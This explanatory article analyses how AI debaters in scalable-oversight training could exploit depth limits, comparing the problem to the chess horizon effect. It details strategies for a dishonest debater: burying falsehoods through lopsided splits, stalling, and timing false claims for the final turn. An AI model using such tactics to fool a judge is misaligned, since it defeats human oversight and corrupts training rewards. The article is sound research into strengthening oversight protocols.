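# Endgame exploitation in AI debate: false claims timed or placed to escape challenge before the depth limit

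## How a debate between AI systems reaches its depth limit

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two systems argue over an answer in front of a weaker judge, who may be a person or a smaller AI model, and the judge's verdict decides their reward. In many versions, the debaters narrow the dispute from the whole answer to one disputed part, then to a part of that part, so that the judge has only one small matter to settle at the end. Researchers class the method under scalable oversight, the search for ways weaker supervisors can give accurate feedback to stronger systems.

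Every practical debate has a maximum number of rounds, so the narrowing has to stop somewhere, and a false statement may survive because the debate ends before anyone exposes it. Sometimes this happens by accident. In endgame exploitation, a debater foresees the end and places or times a false statement so that it escapes challenge. The limit and the debaters' knowledge of it are separate causes of trouble and need separate remedies. A longer debate addresses the limit, while hiding the end from the debaters addresses only their knowledge of it.

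### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed debate as a game. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries only to raise its own chance of winning.

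Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bob is ahead at first because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which puts Alaska ahead. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and Bali leads again. A judge who stopped the debate after Alice's reply would have chosen Alaska for a reason that does not hold. So in their account the debate ends when a debater sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than when the judge feels able to decide. But their formal game has a fixed number of statements, which may run out before either debater resigns.

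Neither debater in the example lists everything that bears on the choice, such as the beaches, the season or the merits of Hawaii. The possible points and counterpoints form a tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. The right answer depends on the whole tree, which is too large to show anyone. One path can still be evidence about the whole tree because opponents choose it. If Alice's answer has a weak branch, Bob gains by steering the debate there, so if a strong Bob fails to find one, that is evidence that none exists. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on every possible continuation, yet a novice who can only count the final score learns something about two openings by watching strong players finish one game. This inference requires capable players on both sides and a path long enough to reach something the judge can settle.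 A depth limit can end the debate before it gets that far.

Debate relies on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false case, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw and keep the debate focused on it. If so, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues present this as an empirical claim, which may be true in some settings and false in others. A lie in this sense need not be intentional, since training reinforces whatever wins.

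Some mathematics shows what the number of turns is worth. Replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Let Alice and Bob alternate statements x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on about a question q. With perfect play on both sides, Alice wins exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

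Alice can win if she has a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on to the end, where the judge H accepts. With no statements, H alone can solve the class of problems known as P. One statement from Alice gives NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Any fixed number n of statements gives the nth level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most complexity theorists believe that each of these classes is larger than the one before, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, a cap on statements that does not grow with the length of the question leaves some questions the judge cannot settle, however honest the debaters are.

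Debate is mainly a way to train a system. Irving and colleagues point out that after training, the system can stop once it has stated its answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one Gemini model to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who attacks her solution, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the training reward.) Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in the blog post of the same title that the team likewise keeps only Alice's first response at deployment. They add that Bob may even lie, so long as the training leaves Alice's first turn correct and aligned. A false statement late in a debate therefore never reaches a user of the finished system. It does harm during training, by causing a wrong answer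 to be rewarded or a right one to be penalized.

### The recursive rules of 2020

The 2018 game lets debaters say whatever they like. In 2019, a team at OpenAI tried free-form debates of this kind with human debaters and found it hard to hold the dishonest side to a clear position. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater claimed not to understand and asked a question in return, which the team interpreted as stalling. Stalling helps only if time runs out, so this was an early form of endgame play among human debaters.

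The team's remedy was recursion, which means starting a new round of debate about one disputed subclaim from the previous round. *Writeup*, a 2020 account of the work by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, gives the full rules. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. A round then goes as follows.

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of two to four supporting claims and may run to 250 characters, counting the claim or objection at its head.
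2. Both then object to the other's argument, again at the same time. They may attack particular claims or the way the claims fit together, within another 250 characters.
3. If the depth limit is above zero, each debater concedes or challenges every objection to its own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument. By challenging one, a debater agrees to let the whole debate turn on it.
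4. One challenged objection becomes the topic of a new round, and the depth limit falls by one. Whoever wins the new round wins the debate.
5. If no challenged objection remains, or if the depth limit is zero, the judge arbitrates. The judge reads the transcript, mostly the final round, and decides whether the claim is better with the objection or without it.

The depth limit, or recursion budget, is the maximum number of times the debaters can recurse. The debater who makes a claim is its asserter, and the one who disputes it is its challenger. Each debater plays both roles, because each makes claims and disputes the other's.

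The rules do not specify how to pick the objection in step 4. To be conservative, the team let the dishonest debater choose, which makes the test severe because that debater can steer the debate away from what it is hiding.

The rules at a depth limit of zero matter most for the endgame. The debaters skip step 3 but still carry out step 2, so both raise objections in the final round and neither can concede, challenge or start another round. The judge therefore receives these objections unanswered, whether they expose real flaws or invent them, and the disputed claims unexamined. How the judge should treat those claims depends on who bears the burden of proof, and the team's arbitration instructions give much more guidance on conceded objections than on unanswered ones.

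Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with an example about counting primes. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater correctly objects that there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). The next round is about the numbers up to 10, where the dishonest debater claims five primes and the honest one counts four. In the round after that, they disagree about whether there are two primes between 5 and 10 or only one.

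Here the dishonest debater tries to exploit the ambiguity of the word "between". There are three primes up to 5, so a total of five up to 10 requires two more, but the only real one is 7. Counting 5 a second time would supply the other. The honest debater blocks this with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate and show the judge the answer. Asked what "between 5 and 10" means, the copy replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. On that definition the intervals meet without overlapping, but the claim of two primes is false. Had the copy included 5, the honest debater would have objected that the intervals overlap and so cannot support the total. No objection remains, and the judge only has to decide whether the numbers from 6 to 10 contain one prime or two.

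That last question is a checkable claim, one small enough for the judge to decide directly and reliably. Checkable claims need not be mathematical. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), two AI systems dispute a complicated software change. One cites a code library's documentation, and the other replies that the version in use differs from the documentation. A person can look up the version number without reading the rest of the code.

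The primes debate stops after two recursions because the debaters have nothing left to dispute, not because of the depth limit. A larger version, which follows an example in Irving and colleagues, shows how the limit can end a debate early. Suppose Alice gives a false total for the primes up to 2²⁰, a little over a million, and splits it into a count for each half of the range. At least one count must be false. Bob picks it, Alice splits that half again, and after twenty halvings a single number remains, which the judge can test. If the debaters are limited to twelve recursions, the final round instead concerns a range of 2⁸, or 256, numbers, and a judge who can test one number may well be unable to count the primes among them.

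Truncation means ending a debate at the limit while a challenged claim is still too large for the judge to check. The claim about the 256 numbers is then an unresolved claim, meaning that its asserter has not conceded it and the debate has not reduced it to one the judge can check. Alice would have reached this point even without knowing about the limit, because all she did was tell one lie at the start and split the range in half each time.

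### Why every debate has a limit

The most obvious reason for a depth limit is the judge's limited time. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. Under their character limits, the arguments and objections in one round can fill 1,000 characters, so ten rounds can reach 10,000 characters, or roughly 1,700 words. Reading them once leaves little of the ten minutes for thought. The judge can concentrate on the final round but may need the earlier ones to understand its claims.

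An AI judge reads faster than a human, but it too can take in only so much text at once, and every added turn costs money when a trainer needs verdicts on a great many debates. The DeepMind team used two or three turns. In preliminary experiments, a third turn didn't help its standard judge, but it did help a judge that the team had deliberately weakened. The team also capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words to protect the judge, because without a cap Bob won almost every debate by writing at length.

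Adding levels to a debate can also greatly increase the number of times it must be repeated to catch a lie. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, study a protocol in which Alice splits her claim into subclaims and Bob picks one at random, with suitable probabilities, for the next round. Suppose that a claim counts as true if a majority of the published papers on it are correct and support it, and that Alice says two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. Bob draws from the two thirds she named, so his chance of picking a false one is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four. If every level of the debate is like this, his chance of following a lie through d levels may be as low as 1 in 4ᵈ. To catch the lie reliably, the trainer has to repeat the debate a number of times that grows like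 4ᵈ, which is about a thousand for five levels and about a million for ten, multiplied by a further factor to make failure rare.

The figure of four depends on how this example splits a claim. The exponential growth would remain even with a better rule for choosing subclaims, because Li and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for any protocol whose only information about human judgment comes from requested verdicts. They also assume that a human can judge whatever claim is left at depth d. A trainer who sets one depth for thousands of different questions can't be sure of this, and some of those questions will need more rounds than they get.

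### How debaters come to know the limit

Telling debaters the depth limit is the simplest way for them to learn it. Under the 2020 rules, both debaters know the limit and can count down to it from round to round. A developer can also tell a model the limit by writing the number of rounds into its prompt.

The order of turns can reveal when a debate will end, even if the prompts omit the number of turns. The DeepMind team's prompts never state this number. Alice learns from her opening prompt that Bob will scrutinise her solution, so she can expect at least one reply. The three-turn version has a separate prompt for her rebuttal, with a notice that Bob has criticised the solution and an instruction to argue against the criticism. She receives that prompt only in the last turn, so a model that reads it is always speaking last.

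Bob's prompts do not mention whether Alice will answer him, but he can learn this from repeated play because debates within a training run share the same order of turns. For each problem, the training procedure of Kenton and colleagues picks one turn at random, samples several different responses at that turn, plays each through to a verdict and uses the resulting rewards to update the model. The opponent can rebut a response given in an early turn, but a response in the last turn goes straight to the judge. Over many games the model can therefore learn to argue differently when no reply is coming, without any explicit notion of a limit. A debater "knows" the limit in the sense that matters here if its behaviour changes with its position in the debate. How much trained models actually do this is an empirical question.

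A debater with this knowledge can use two exploits. A buried falsehood is a false subclaim placed where exposing it would take more rounds than the recursion budget allows. A last-turn falsehood is a new false statement made in a turn the opponent cannot reply to.

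## The horizon effect in game-tree search and in debate

Chess programmers ran into the depth limit decades before anyone proposed AI debate. A chess program can rarely search to the end of a game, so it looks a fixed number of moves ahead and scores the positions it finds there. When something decisive lies just past that point, the score leaves it out and the program chooses a bad move. Hans Berliner (1973) named this error the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. He described two forms of it, one of which resembles a buried falsehood in debate and the other a last-turn falsehood.

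### Scoring a game before it ends

A typical chess position offers about 35 moves, and an average game lasts about 80 plies (moves by one side). According to *Giraffe* (2015), which describes a chess program, the full tree of possible games has a size of roughly 10¹²³, far too large to search. Most programs therefore stop every line of play at the same depth, called the horizon, and score the position there with a static evaluation function, a formula that uses only what is on the board and does not look ahead. The simplest version adds up the value of each side's pieces. The program then works back from these scores, assuming that each side picks its best move, and plays the move that leads to the best score it can force.

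*Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974), a thesis that revises the 1973 paper, gives a position where the two sides have equal material but one is about to capture the other's queen. A program that looks only one ply ahead and counts the pieces scores this position as level. It may therefore take a rook with its queen to reach the position, and then lose the queen to the reply. Berliner writes that for such a program, "anything that is not detectable at evaluation time does not exist".

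Berliner attributes the error to the combination of the static evaluation and the rule for ending the search. Even a crude count would do no harm if the search always ran to checkmate or stopped only at settled positions. Programs of the time tried to reach settled positions with a quiescence search, which plays out captures past the horizon until the position calms down. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, calls a position noisy if threats or other dynamics make its static score unreliable, and quiet otherwise. In Berliner's classic example, the search treats a noisy position as quiet.

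### A bishop that cannot be saved

Chess notation labels the columns of the board a to h and the rows 1 to 8. It is White's turn, and a black pawn on b5 attacks White's bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but Black then advances another pawn from c5 to c4, attacking and trapping the bishop. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, a translation of his 1983 article, remarks that any human player can see at once that the bishop is lost.

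The program searches three plies and then checks for captures only. Its calculation runs as follows.

1. It tries the retreat to b3. Black advances the pawn to c4, and White makes some third move. The check for captures finds that the pawn can take the bishop, so this line scores as the loss of a bishop.
2. It tries advancing a pawn from e4 to e5, where the pawn attacks Black's knight on f6. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight in return. Black does better to take the pawn.
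3. White now retreats the bishop to b3, which is the third ply. The check for captures finds no way for Black to win the bishop. The advance to c4 would trap it, but that move is not a capture, so the check leaves it out.
4. This line scores as the loss of one pawn. That is better than losing a bishop, so the program advances the pawn to e5.

Once Black has taken the pawn, the program searches again and finds the bishop still in danger. It can now give up a rook for Black's bishop on d7, let the knight recapture, and retreat its own bishop to b3 on the third ply. The advance to c4 again falls outside the search. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

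The program picks the line with the best score after three plies. Delaying moves score well because they push losses past the third ply, where the search doesn't count them, so the program delays without being instructed to. A debater trained on verdicts from truncated debates could learn to delay in the same way.

Berliner calls this the negative horizon effect. In the positive horizon effect, the program goes after a gain too early or counts a gain it cannot keep. In one of his examples, White would like a knight on e5, a strong central square, but Black can drive it away with a pawn. The program searches five plies. It finds a line in which an exchange of pawns and an exchange of rooks take up the first four plies and the knight reaches e5 on the fifth. Black's pawn move would come on the sixth. The program therefore scores the knight as well placed and exchanges pawns to reach that position.

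### Matching the parts of search and debate

Debate has the structure of a game tree in a literal sense. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) defines it as a game in extensive form, which means a tree of successive moves that stops wherever the rules end the dialogue. The parts of a chess search then have these counterparts:

| Chess search | Debate |
|---|---|
| Position | Disputed claim |
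| Finished game, which the rules of chess decide | Checkable claim, which the judge decides reliably |
| Static evaluation at the horizon | The judge's unaided verdict on an unresolved claim |
| Search depth | Recursion budget |
| Delaying move | A way of splitting a claim that uses up rounds |
| Gain made on the last ply | Last-turn falsehood |

The judge's unaided verdict resembles a static evaluation because the judge must score a claim by how it looks, without seeing the arguments that further rounds would have produced. The verdict's reliability therefore depends largely on where the debate stops.

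A chess program follows many lines to a shallow depth, whereas a debate follows a single line and can go deeper for the same effort. Li and colleagues point out that checking a claim exhaustively takes qᵈ verdicts, where q is the number of subclaims at each split and d is the number of levels. With ten subclaims and six levels, that is a million verdicts. A debate has only one endpoint to score, so a wrong verdict there decides the outcome.

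In the debate over Alice's false count of the primes up to 2²⁰, she can make a delaying move by splitting the range unevenly. Halving the range each time would leave 256 numbers in dispute after twelve recursions. Suppose she instead splits off the lowest thousand numbers, gives the correct count for them, and leaves the whole error in the count for the rest. Bob has to dispute the second count, since it is the only false one. If Alice keeps splitting off the next thousand in the same way, 1,036,576 numbers are still in dispute after twelve recursions.

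Each of these splits is valid, since the two counts add up to the total Alice is defending. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, a debater can lose at once for offering a split that breaks the rules for combining subclaims. But a rule that tests only whether the counts add up would accept all of Alice's splits. Barnes and colleagues list delay among the dishonest strategies that their rules might permit, along with creating confusion and forcing a draw.

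### Where the analogy fails

In Berliner's example, the same program chooses the moves and misjudges the final position, so the error harms only its own play. In a debate, the judge scores the endpoint, but the debaters choose the path to it. A debater may correctly predict that two more rounds would expose its claim.

Games between people and early chess computers offer a closer parallel to this. Friedel describes a position in which White has a bishop, and Black has several pawns and a knight that White's king can capture immediately. Taking the knight loses, because Black's king then comes forward to support the pawns. Playing against a commercial chess computer in 1983, Friedel moved his king away instead. The computer's search included the winning advance of its own king, but it also found that White could then return and take the knight. The computer gave up a pawn to push that capture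 past its horizon, then a second pawn two moves later, and the game ended in a draw. Friedel explains that if White's king had stayed beside the knight, the search would have shown that the knight was lost anyway, and the computer would have gone on to win. The computer sacrificed the pawns because its search had a horizon, but Friedel could provoke the sacrifices only because he knew roughly where that horizon was.

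Delay also has a disadvantage in chess that it may not have in debate. White's program gives up a pawn, or a rook for a bishop, with each postponement, and this lowers its score. Alice gives up nothing when she states the correct number of primes in a range of a thousand. Unless the rules penalize her for the rounds she uses, there is more reason to delay in debate than in chess.

A bigger difference is that a chess game continues after each search. Once the opponent replies, the program searches again from a position two plies further on, and the loss it had hidden comes back within its search depth. If the program keeps delaying, it eventually loses the bishop anyway, and the result of the game reflects that loss. A truncated debate has no next move, so nothing later in that debate can correct a verdict that favours a false claim.

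The same distinction appears in research on time limits in other kinds of training. An agent trained to maximise its reward over a fixed period has no objective beyond it. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent that can observe the remaining time learns to stay where it is when it can't reach a goal in time. The paper's alternative treats the time limit as an interruption and adds an estimate of the reward the agent would have earned by continuing. Applying this to debate would require an estimate of how the unfinished debate would have gone. If the same judge supplies that estimate by looking at the unresolved claim, the method brings back the static evaluation it was meant to replace.

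In debate, unlike in game-tree search, an opponent who sees past the depth limit can tell the judge about it. Irving and colleagues consider a 100-move debate about who wins a game that might last longer. If the losing player can hold out for more than 100 moves, Alice can answer that the debate is too short to settle the question. The debaters then play the game itself, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. Bob refutes her if he wins within 100 moves; otherwise, she has shown that the result depends on lines too long for the debate. Delay counts as honest evidence here because Alice has said in advance what it is meant to prove.

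Alice's plea of ignorance fails if Bob can settle the question by a short line that avoids the long ones, so she has to show more than that long lines exist. In Go, for example, professional games very rarely last beyond 400 moves. Researchers have constructed artificial games lasting over 10⁴⁷ moves, but these don't affect who wins an ordinary game.

This defence relies on a judge who rewards justified admissions of ignorance. Irving and colleagues warn that if such admissions always win, debate stops producing answers. A trainer would notice that, but might miss the opposite failure, in which an opponent cannot win by pointing out that a debater should have admitted ignorance. Bob's warning that Alice's claim would collapse in nine more rounds is also harder to test in an ordinary argument than in a board game. A dishonest Bob can say the same about a true claim, and the judge cannot see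 those rounds. If Alice makes a false claim in the last turn, Bob cannot respond to it, though he may have given a general warning earlier.

### More depth, and steadier places to stop

Chess programmers early on tried a form of the obvious remedy, searching further. Greenblatt's 1967 program searched two plies further along the line it was about to prefer, to check whether the line was still preferable. In the bishop example, this reveals the advance to c4. It does not deal with threats that take two or more moves to carry out, and Berliner concluded that merely shifting the horizon could not solve the problem. Lecture notes from UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) give a similar case, in which a program searching seven levels sacrifices a pawn to push the capture of a trapped knight just beyond that depth. Tony Marsland, in a 1992 encyclopedia article quoted on the Chessprogramming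 Wiki, still listed the effect as an unresolved defect of chess programs.

Better search has nonetheless made many of the old traps harmless. In another of Friedel's positions, many early programs gave away four pawns trying to save a rook, and turned a win into a draw. When he republished the article in 2020, he wanted readers to see the mistake on his web page, but the page's chess engine won easily even with a thousandth of a second per move.

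The same mixed result should hold for debate. Raising the recursion budget from twelve to twenty exposes Alice's lie about the primes if she splits the range in half each time. If she splits off a thousand numbers at a time, Bob needs more than a thousand rounds, and if Alice knows the new budget, she can make the pieces smaller still. Extra rounds therefore work well when a debate runs out of time by accident, but poorly against a debater who can choose splits that use up all the available rounds.

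Another check borrowed from chess is how settled the dispute is when it stops. Irving and colleagues propose asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If each new statement still reverses that opinion at the end, the dispute is unsettled and the verdict deserves little trust. A steady opinion is weaker evidence that the dispute is settled, because the decisive point may not have been made yet. In the chess example, the program's check for captures found nothing wrong after White's bishop retreated to b3, but Black could still win the bishop two moves later.

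## When a depth limit lets a false claim win

A depth limit hides a flaw only under certain conditions. The argument that a debater benefits from placing a false claim beyond the limit has five premises.

1. The claim needs more rounds than the recursion budget allows before the debate reaches something checkable.
2. The debaters foresee the limit.
3. The asserter influences how claims are split.
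4. The judge is less accurate on unresolved claims than on checkable ones.
5. Training rewards only winning.

If all five conditions hold, an asserter with a false claim does better by keeping the flaw out of reach than by splitting the claim in a way that exposes it. Burying a flaw this way does not depend on foresight, but saving a falsehood for the last turn does.

### Working backwards from the final round

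Backward induction is the usual way to solve a game with a fixed end. It finds the best move in the last round, uses that result to find the best move in the round before, and continues back to the start. Let J(c) be the judge's acceptance rate for a claim c, meaning the probability that the judge accepts c without further argument. Let Vₙ(c) be the asserter's chance of winning a debate about c with n rounds left, if both sides play as well as possible. Then

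V₀(c) = J(c)

Vₙ(c) = max over splits D of [ min over subclaims s in D of Vₙ₋₁(s) ]

With no rounds left, the asserter's chance of winning is the judge's acceptance rate. With n rounds left, the asserter offers a split D, the challenger attacks whichever subclaim leaves the asserter worst off, and the debate continues on that subclaim with n − 1 rounds left. The asserter's best split is therefore the one whose weakest subclaim is hardest to attack. If the debate reaches a checkable claim early, the judge decides it at once and the remaining rounds make no difference.

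The step from the parts to the whole has to count as a subclaim. Suppose Alice says that a file contains 301 errors because each half contains 150. Both counts may be right, but the total is wrong, and Bob can win only if the rules let him dispute the addition. In ordinary arguments, the faulty step is harder to see. In *Debate update*, a follow-up on OpenAI's experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano describe dishonest arguments in which every claim is correct but the overall implication is misleading. They responded by adding a "meta-debate" question to each argument: given everything put forward in this round, which answer is better? The honest debater can recurse on that question, but this uses up a round like any other recursion. A debater can therefore hide a flaw below the depth limit whether it lies in the inference or in the parts.

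Once the inference counts as a part, every false claim has at least one false part. Suppose Bob can tell which part is false (flaws that no debater can locate are a separate problem), and the depth limit allows enough rounds for every permitted way of splitting to end in a checkable claim. Bob attacks a false part in every round, so the debate ends at a false checkable claim, and Alice's chance of winning is at most the judge's error rate on such claims. If the debate reaches the limit first, it ends at a false claim that is still too big to check. Bob can then guarantee only that Alice's chance of winning is at most the judge's error rate on unresolved claims. Alice has some choice over where the debate ends, so she will steer it towards the false claim that the judge is most likely to accept.

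Truncation harms honest asserters too, because a challenger can steer the debate towards a true subclaim that looks doubtful and let the debate end there. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge accepts 95% of true checkable claims and 5% of false ones, but 60% of true unresolved claims and 40% of false ones. With enough rounds, an honest asserter wins 95% of the time and a lying one 5%. If the limit truncates every debate, those figures become 60% and 40%. An asserter who knows the right answer and can choose it should still do so, but the advantage of honesty falls from 90 percentage points to 20. An asserter who has to defend a wrong answer can raise its chance of winning from 5% to 40% by keeping the flaw in a subclaim that the debate doesn't resolve. If the judge shares a common misconception, and so accepts a particular false claim more often than the true one, even an asserter who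 knows the truth does better by lying.

### A count over 1,024 entries

Suppose Alice gives a false count of the errors in a file of 1,024 entries, and the judge can check one entry. In each round, Alice splits the disputed range in two and states a count for each part, and Bob disputes the false count. Alice can halve the range each time or, as with the primes, split off a small piece, here a single entry, and count it correctly.

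| Rounds used | Entries in dispute after halving | Entries in dispute after splitting off one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 6 | 16 | 1,018 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,014 |

With a limit of ten rounds, halving brings Alice to a single entry, and she loses unless the judge misjudges that entry. Splitting off one entry at a time would take 1,023 rounds to reach a single entry. After ten rounds, the judge has to decide whether a count over 1,014 entries is right, and can do little more than guess. The maximum in the formula comes from this second way of splitting.

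With a budget of six rounds, how Alice splits the range may not matter. If the judge can't check 16 entries any more than 1,018, the limit protects her lie either way. Uneven splits make the most difference when the budget would have been large enough with even splits.

### A limit that exists and a limit that debaters know

Alice does not need to know the budget to do this. After n rounds, halving leaves 1,024/2ⁿ entries in dispute, and splitting off single entries leaves 1,024 − n. Single-entry splits leave more in dispute for every budget from 1 to 1,022 rounds. Unless the judge is better at checking longer counts, they are at least as good for her whatever the budget is. A model that had only learned over many games that lopsided splits tend to win would behave the same way. The limit makes burying a false claim advantageous even if no one has told the debaters about it.

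Knowing the limit mainly helps Alice stall less obviously. A long run of single-entry splits looks evasive, and a judge might hold it against her. If she knows she has to last only six rounds, she can split off a quarter of the range each time, which looks more reasonable and still leaves about 180 entries in dispute.

To benefit from a last-turn falsehood, Alice needs to know, or guess well, which turn is the last. If she invents a new fact one turn too early, Bob can refute it, and she may end up worse off than if she had kept quiet. Kovařík and Carey remark in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that debaters can make much bolder claims when they are certain that the opponent cannot react. Economists know a similar effect from repeated games, where cooperation can unravel backwards from a final round that both players foresee.

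Experimenters sometimes tell debaters how long the debate will last. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), each debater's system prompt specifies that the debate will last three rounds and that winning is the primary objective.

But a known depth limit does no harm by itself. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a wide range of problems, the honest side can always force a win in a debate whose fixed length both sides know in advance. In one of their protocols, Bob speaks last and points to a step in Alice's calculation that he says is wrong. Alice cannot reply, but a false accusation doesn't help Bob because the judge checks that step directly. A false claim on the last turn can therefore win only if the judge cannot check it and the opponent cannot reply.

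### Dropping the other premises

With enough rounds, the debate is not truncated, so the argument that truncation lets a false claim win does not apply. Irving and colleagues point out that a long chain of reasoning can become a shallow tree if a debater first states the conclusion of the first half, so that the dispute can move to one half or the other. If each split is even, a billion steps take only thirty rounds. They also note that this method still requires some depth, since even averaging a large data set takes a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of its size.

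Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how a single challenge can replace all of those rounds. They model a calculation as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates, each with two inputs. A step-by-step debate starts at the final output and moves back one gate per turn, so a deep circuit needs a long debate. In the single-challenge version, Alice first writes out the value of every gate, and Bob then names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's name, value and two inputs, which take log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates, or about 23 bits for a million gates. In the counting example, Alice would mark each of the 1,024 entries as an error or not and keep a running total, and Bob would point to one bad line. Alice couldn't hide a false claim deep in the count, because the dispute goes straight from the whole count to one line.

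This works only if Alice can write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes calculations that are short in a form an AI system can check but far too long for it to write out in a form a person can check. Barnes and Christiano write that if there is enough computing power to check all the steps, both debaters could write out their full proofs and a model trained to imitate a human could look for flaws, with no need for a complicated debate. The depth limit is therefore most dangerous for the questions that need recursion.

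Taking the choice of split away from the asserter also prevents this kind of burial. In the version of the prime-counting debate that Irving and colleagues describe, Alice has to give the count up to the midpoint of the disputed range. The maximum in the formula then covers only the even split. Few ordinary claims have a midpoint, so rules that force even splits are harder to write for them. An asserter who is free to choose can also cause problems without splitting unevenly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* explains that in the original form of recursive debate, a debater can break an easy question into hard subclaims.

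Li and colleagues restrict the asserter without dictating how she splits a claim. In their protocol, Bob wins at once if he can show that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in her subclaims. For example, if she says that 50 out of 99 papers support a claim, a mistake about one paper is enough to overturn the majority. This rule would not stop Alice from splitting off single entries, because a total that rests on two counts has a sensitivity of 2 on their measure wherever she divides the range. The debate would still end at a count over 1,014 entries, which the judge cannot decide in the way their guarantee requires.

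Sharing control of the path does not help either. Barnes and Christiano considered choosing at random which debater decides where to recurse. The dishonest debater can then repeat the same question whenever it has control, and the debate may go on indefinitely without reaching anything the judge can understand. Under a depth limit, this repetition wastes about half the rounds. In a ten-round debate over 1,024 entries, the honest debater would control about five rounds, and halving the entries in each would still leave 32.

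If the judge were as accurate on unresolved claims as on checkable ones, truncation would do no harm, but there would also be no reason to recurse. An early experiment by Irving and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a shorter debate loses. Two debaters disagreed about which handwritten digit an image showed, and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that could see nothing else. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time, and a judge trained on four pixels managed 48.2%. When debaters chose the pixels and the dishonest one had to commit to its answer in advance, the honest side won 88.9% of the debates with six pixels and 85.2% with four. Removing two pixels lowered the judge's accuracy by 11 percentage points without debaters, but lowered the honest side's win rate by less than 4, so skilled opposition made up for much of the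 lost length. The setting made honesty easier to defend, though, because neither debater could lie about a pixel.

With a third turn, training under Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge produced solutions almost as accurate as training under the standard judge with two turns. This fits the premise, since a reply helps most when the judge would otherwise be guessing. But the result doesn't clearly show that the reply exposed hidden errors, because the team also reports that Bob's criticisms and Alice's rebuttals did not develop as they had hoped.

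The last premise, that only winning counts, matters because it gives a liar who expects exposure a reason to gamble. Irving and colleagues observe that a player who is losing at Go starts a large fight, which worsens the expected score but improves the chance of winning, because the size of a defeat is irrelevant. They suggest that the judge could instead award a score between −1 and 1, so that a move that adds risk and lowers the average result would no longer be worthwhile. This would discourage such gambles, but it would not by itself discourage burial. In the invented example above, burial raises the liar's chance of winning from 5% to 40%, which improves the average result as well. The judge would also have to penalize unresolved claims by giving them low scores.

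Rewarding wins can also distort honest statements. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, the correct probability of an event is 98%, and a dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the debater with the figure closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest one wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano replaced the simple win with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities.

Who chooses the answers also affects how often a debater has a reason to hide something. Irving and colleagues let debaters pick their own answers, and both may pick the same one, so nobody has to lie. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* assigns the debaters opposing statements and forbids them to concede, so a debater with a false statement has nothing to lose by hiding its weakest point. Although such experiments are a good test of what a liar can get away with, they are weak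 evidence of how often debaters would lie if they could choose their own answers.

### What a debate of N rounds can settle

Kovařík and Carey give the clearest mathematical results on debates that are too short. They describe the world as a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question is about a quantity that depends on those features. Each debater states an answer, then reveals one feature to the judge in each of N rounds. The judge updates correctly on the revealed values but ignores that the debaters chose which features to reveal. A debater scores well if its answer is closer to the judge's final estimate than its opponent's is.

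If the quantity depends on N features or fewer, N rounds are enough. Either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone, so the judge's estimate is exactly right whatever the other side does, and the best strategy is to give the true answer.

If the right answer depends on N + 1 features, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose the answer is 1 if all N + 1 features equal exactly 1, and 0 otherwise, and that they do all equal 1. The honest debater can reveal only N of them, and the opponent spends its turns on irrelevant features. The judge considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely for the remaining feature, so it gives that feature zero probability of being exactly 1 and answers 0. The error is 1, the largest possible. Under the judge's own beliefs, this case has probability zero, so the average case is more informative.

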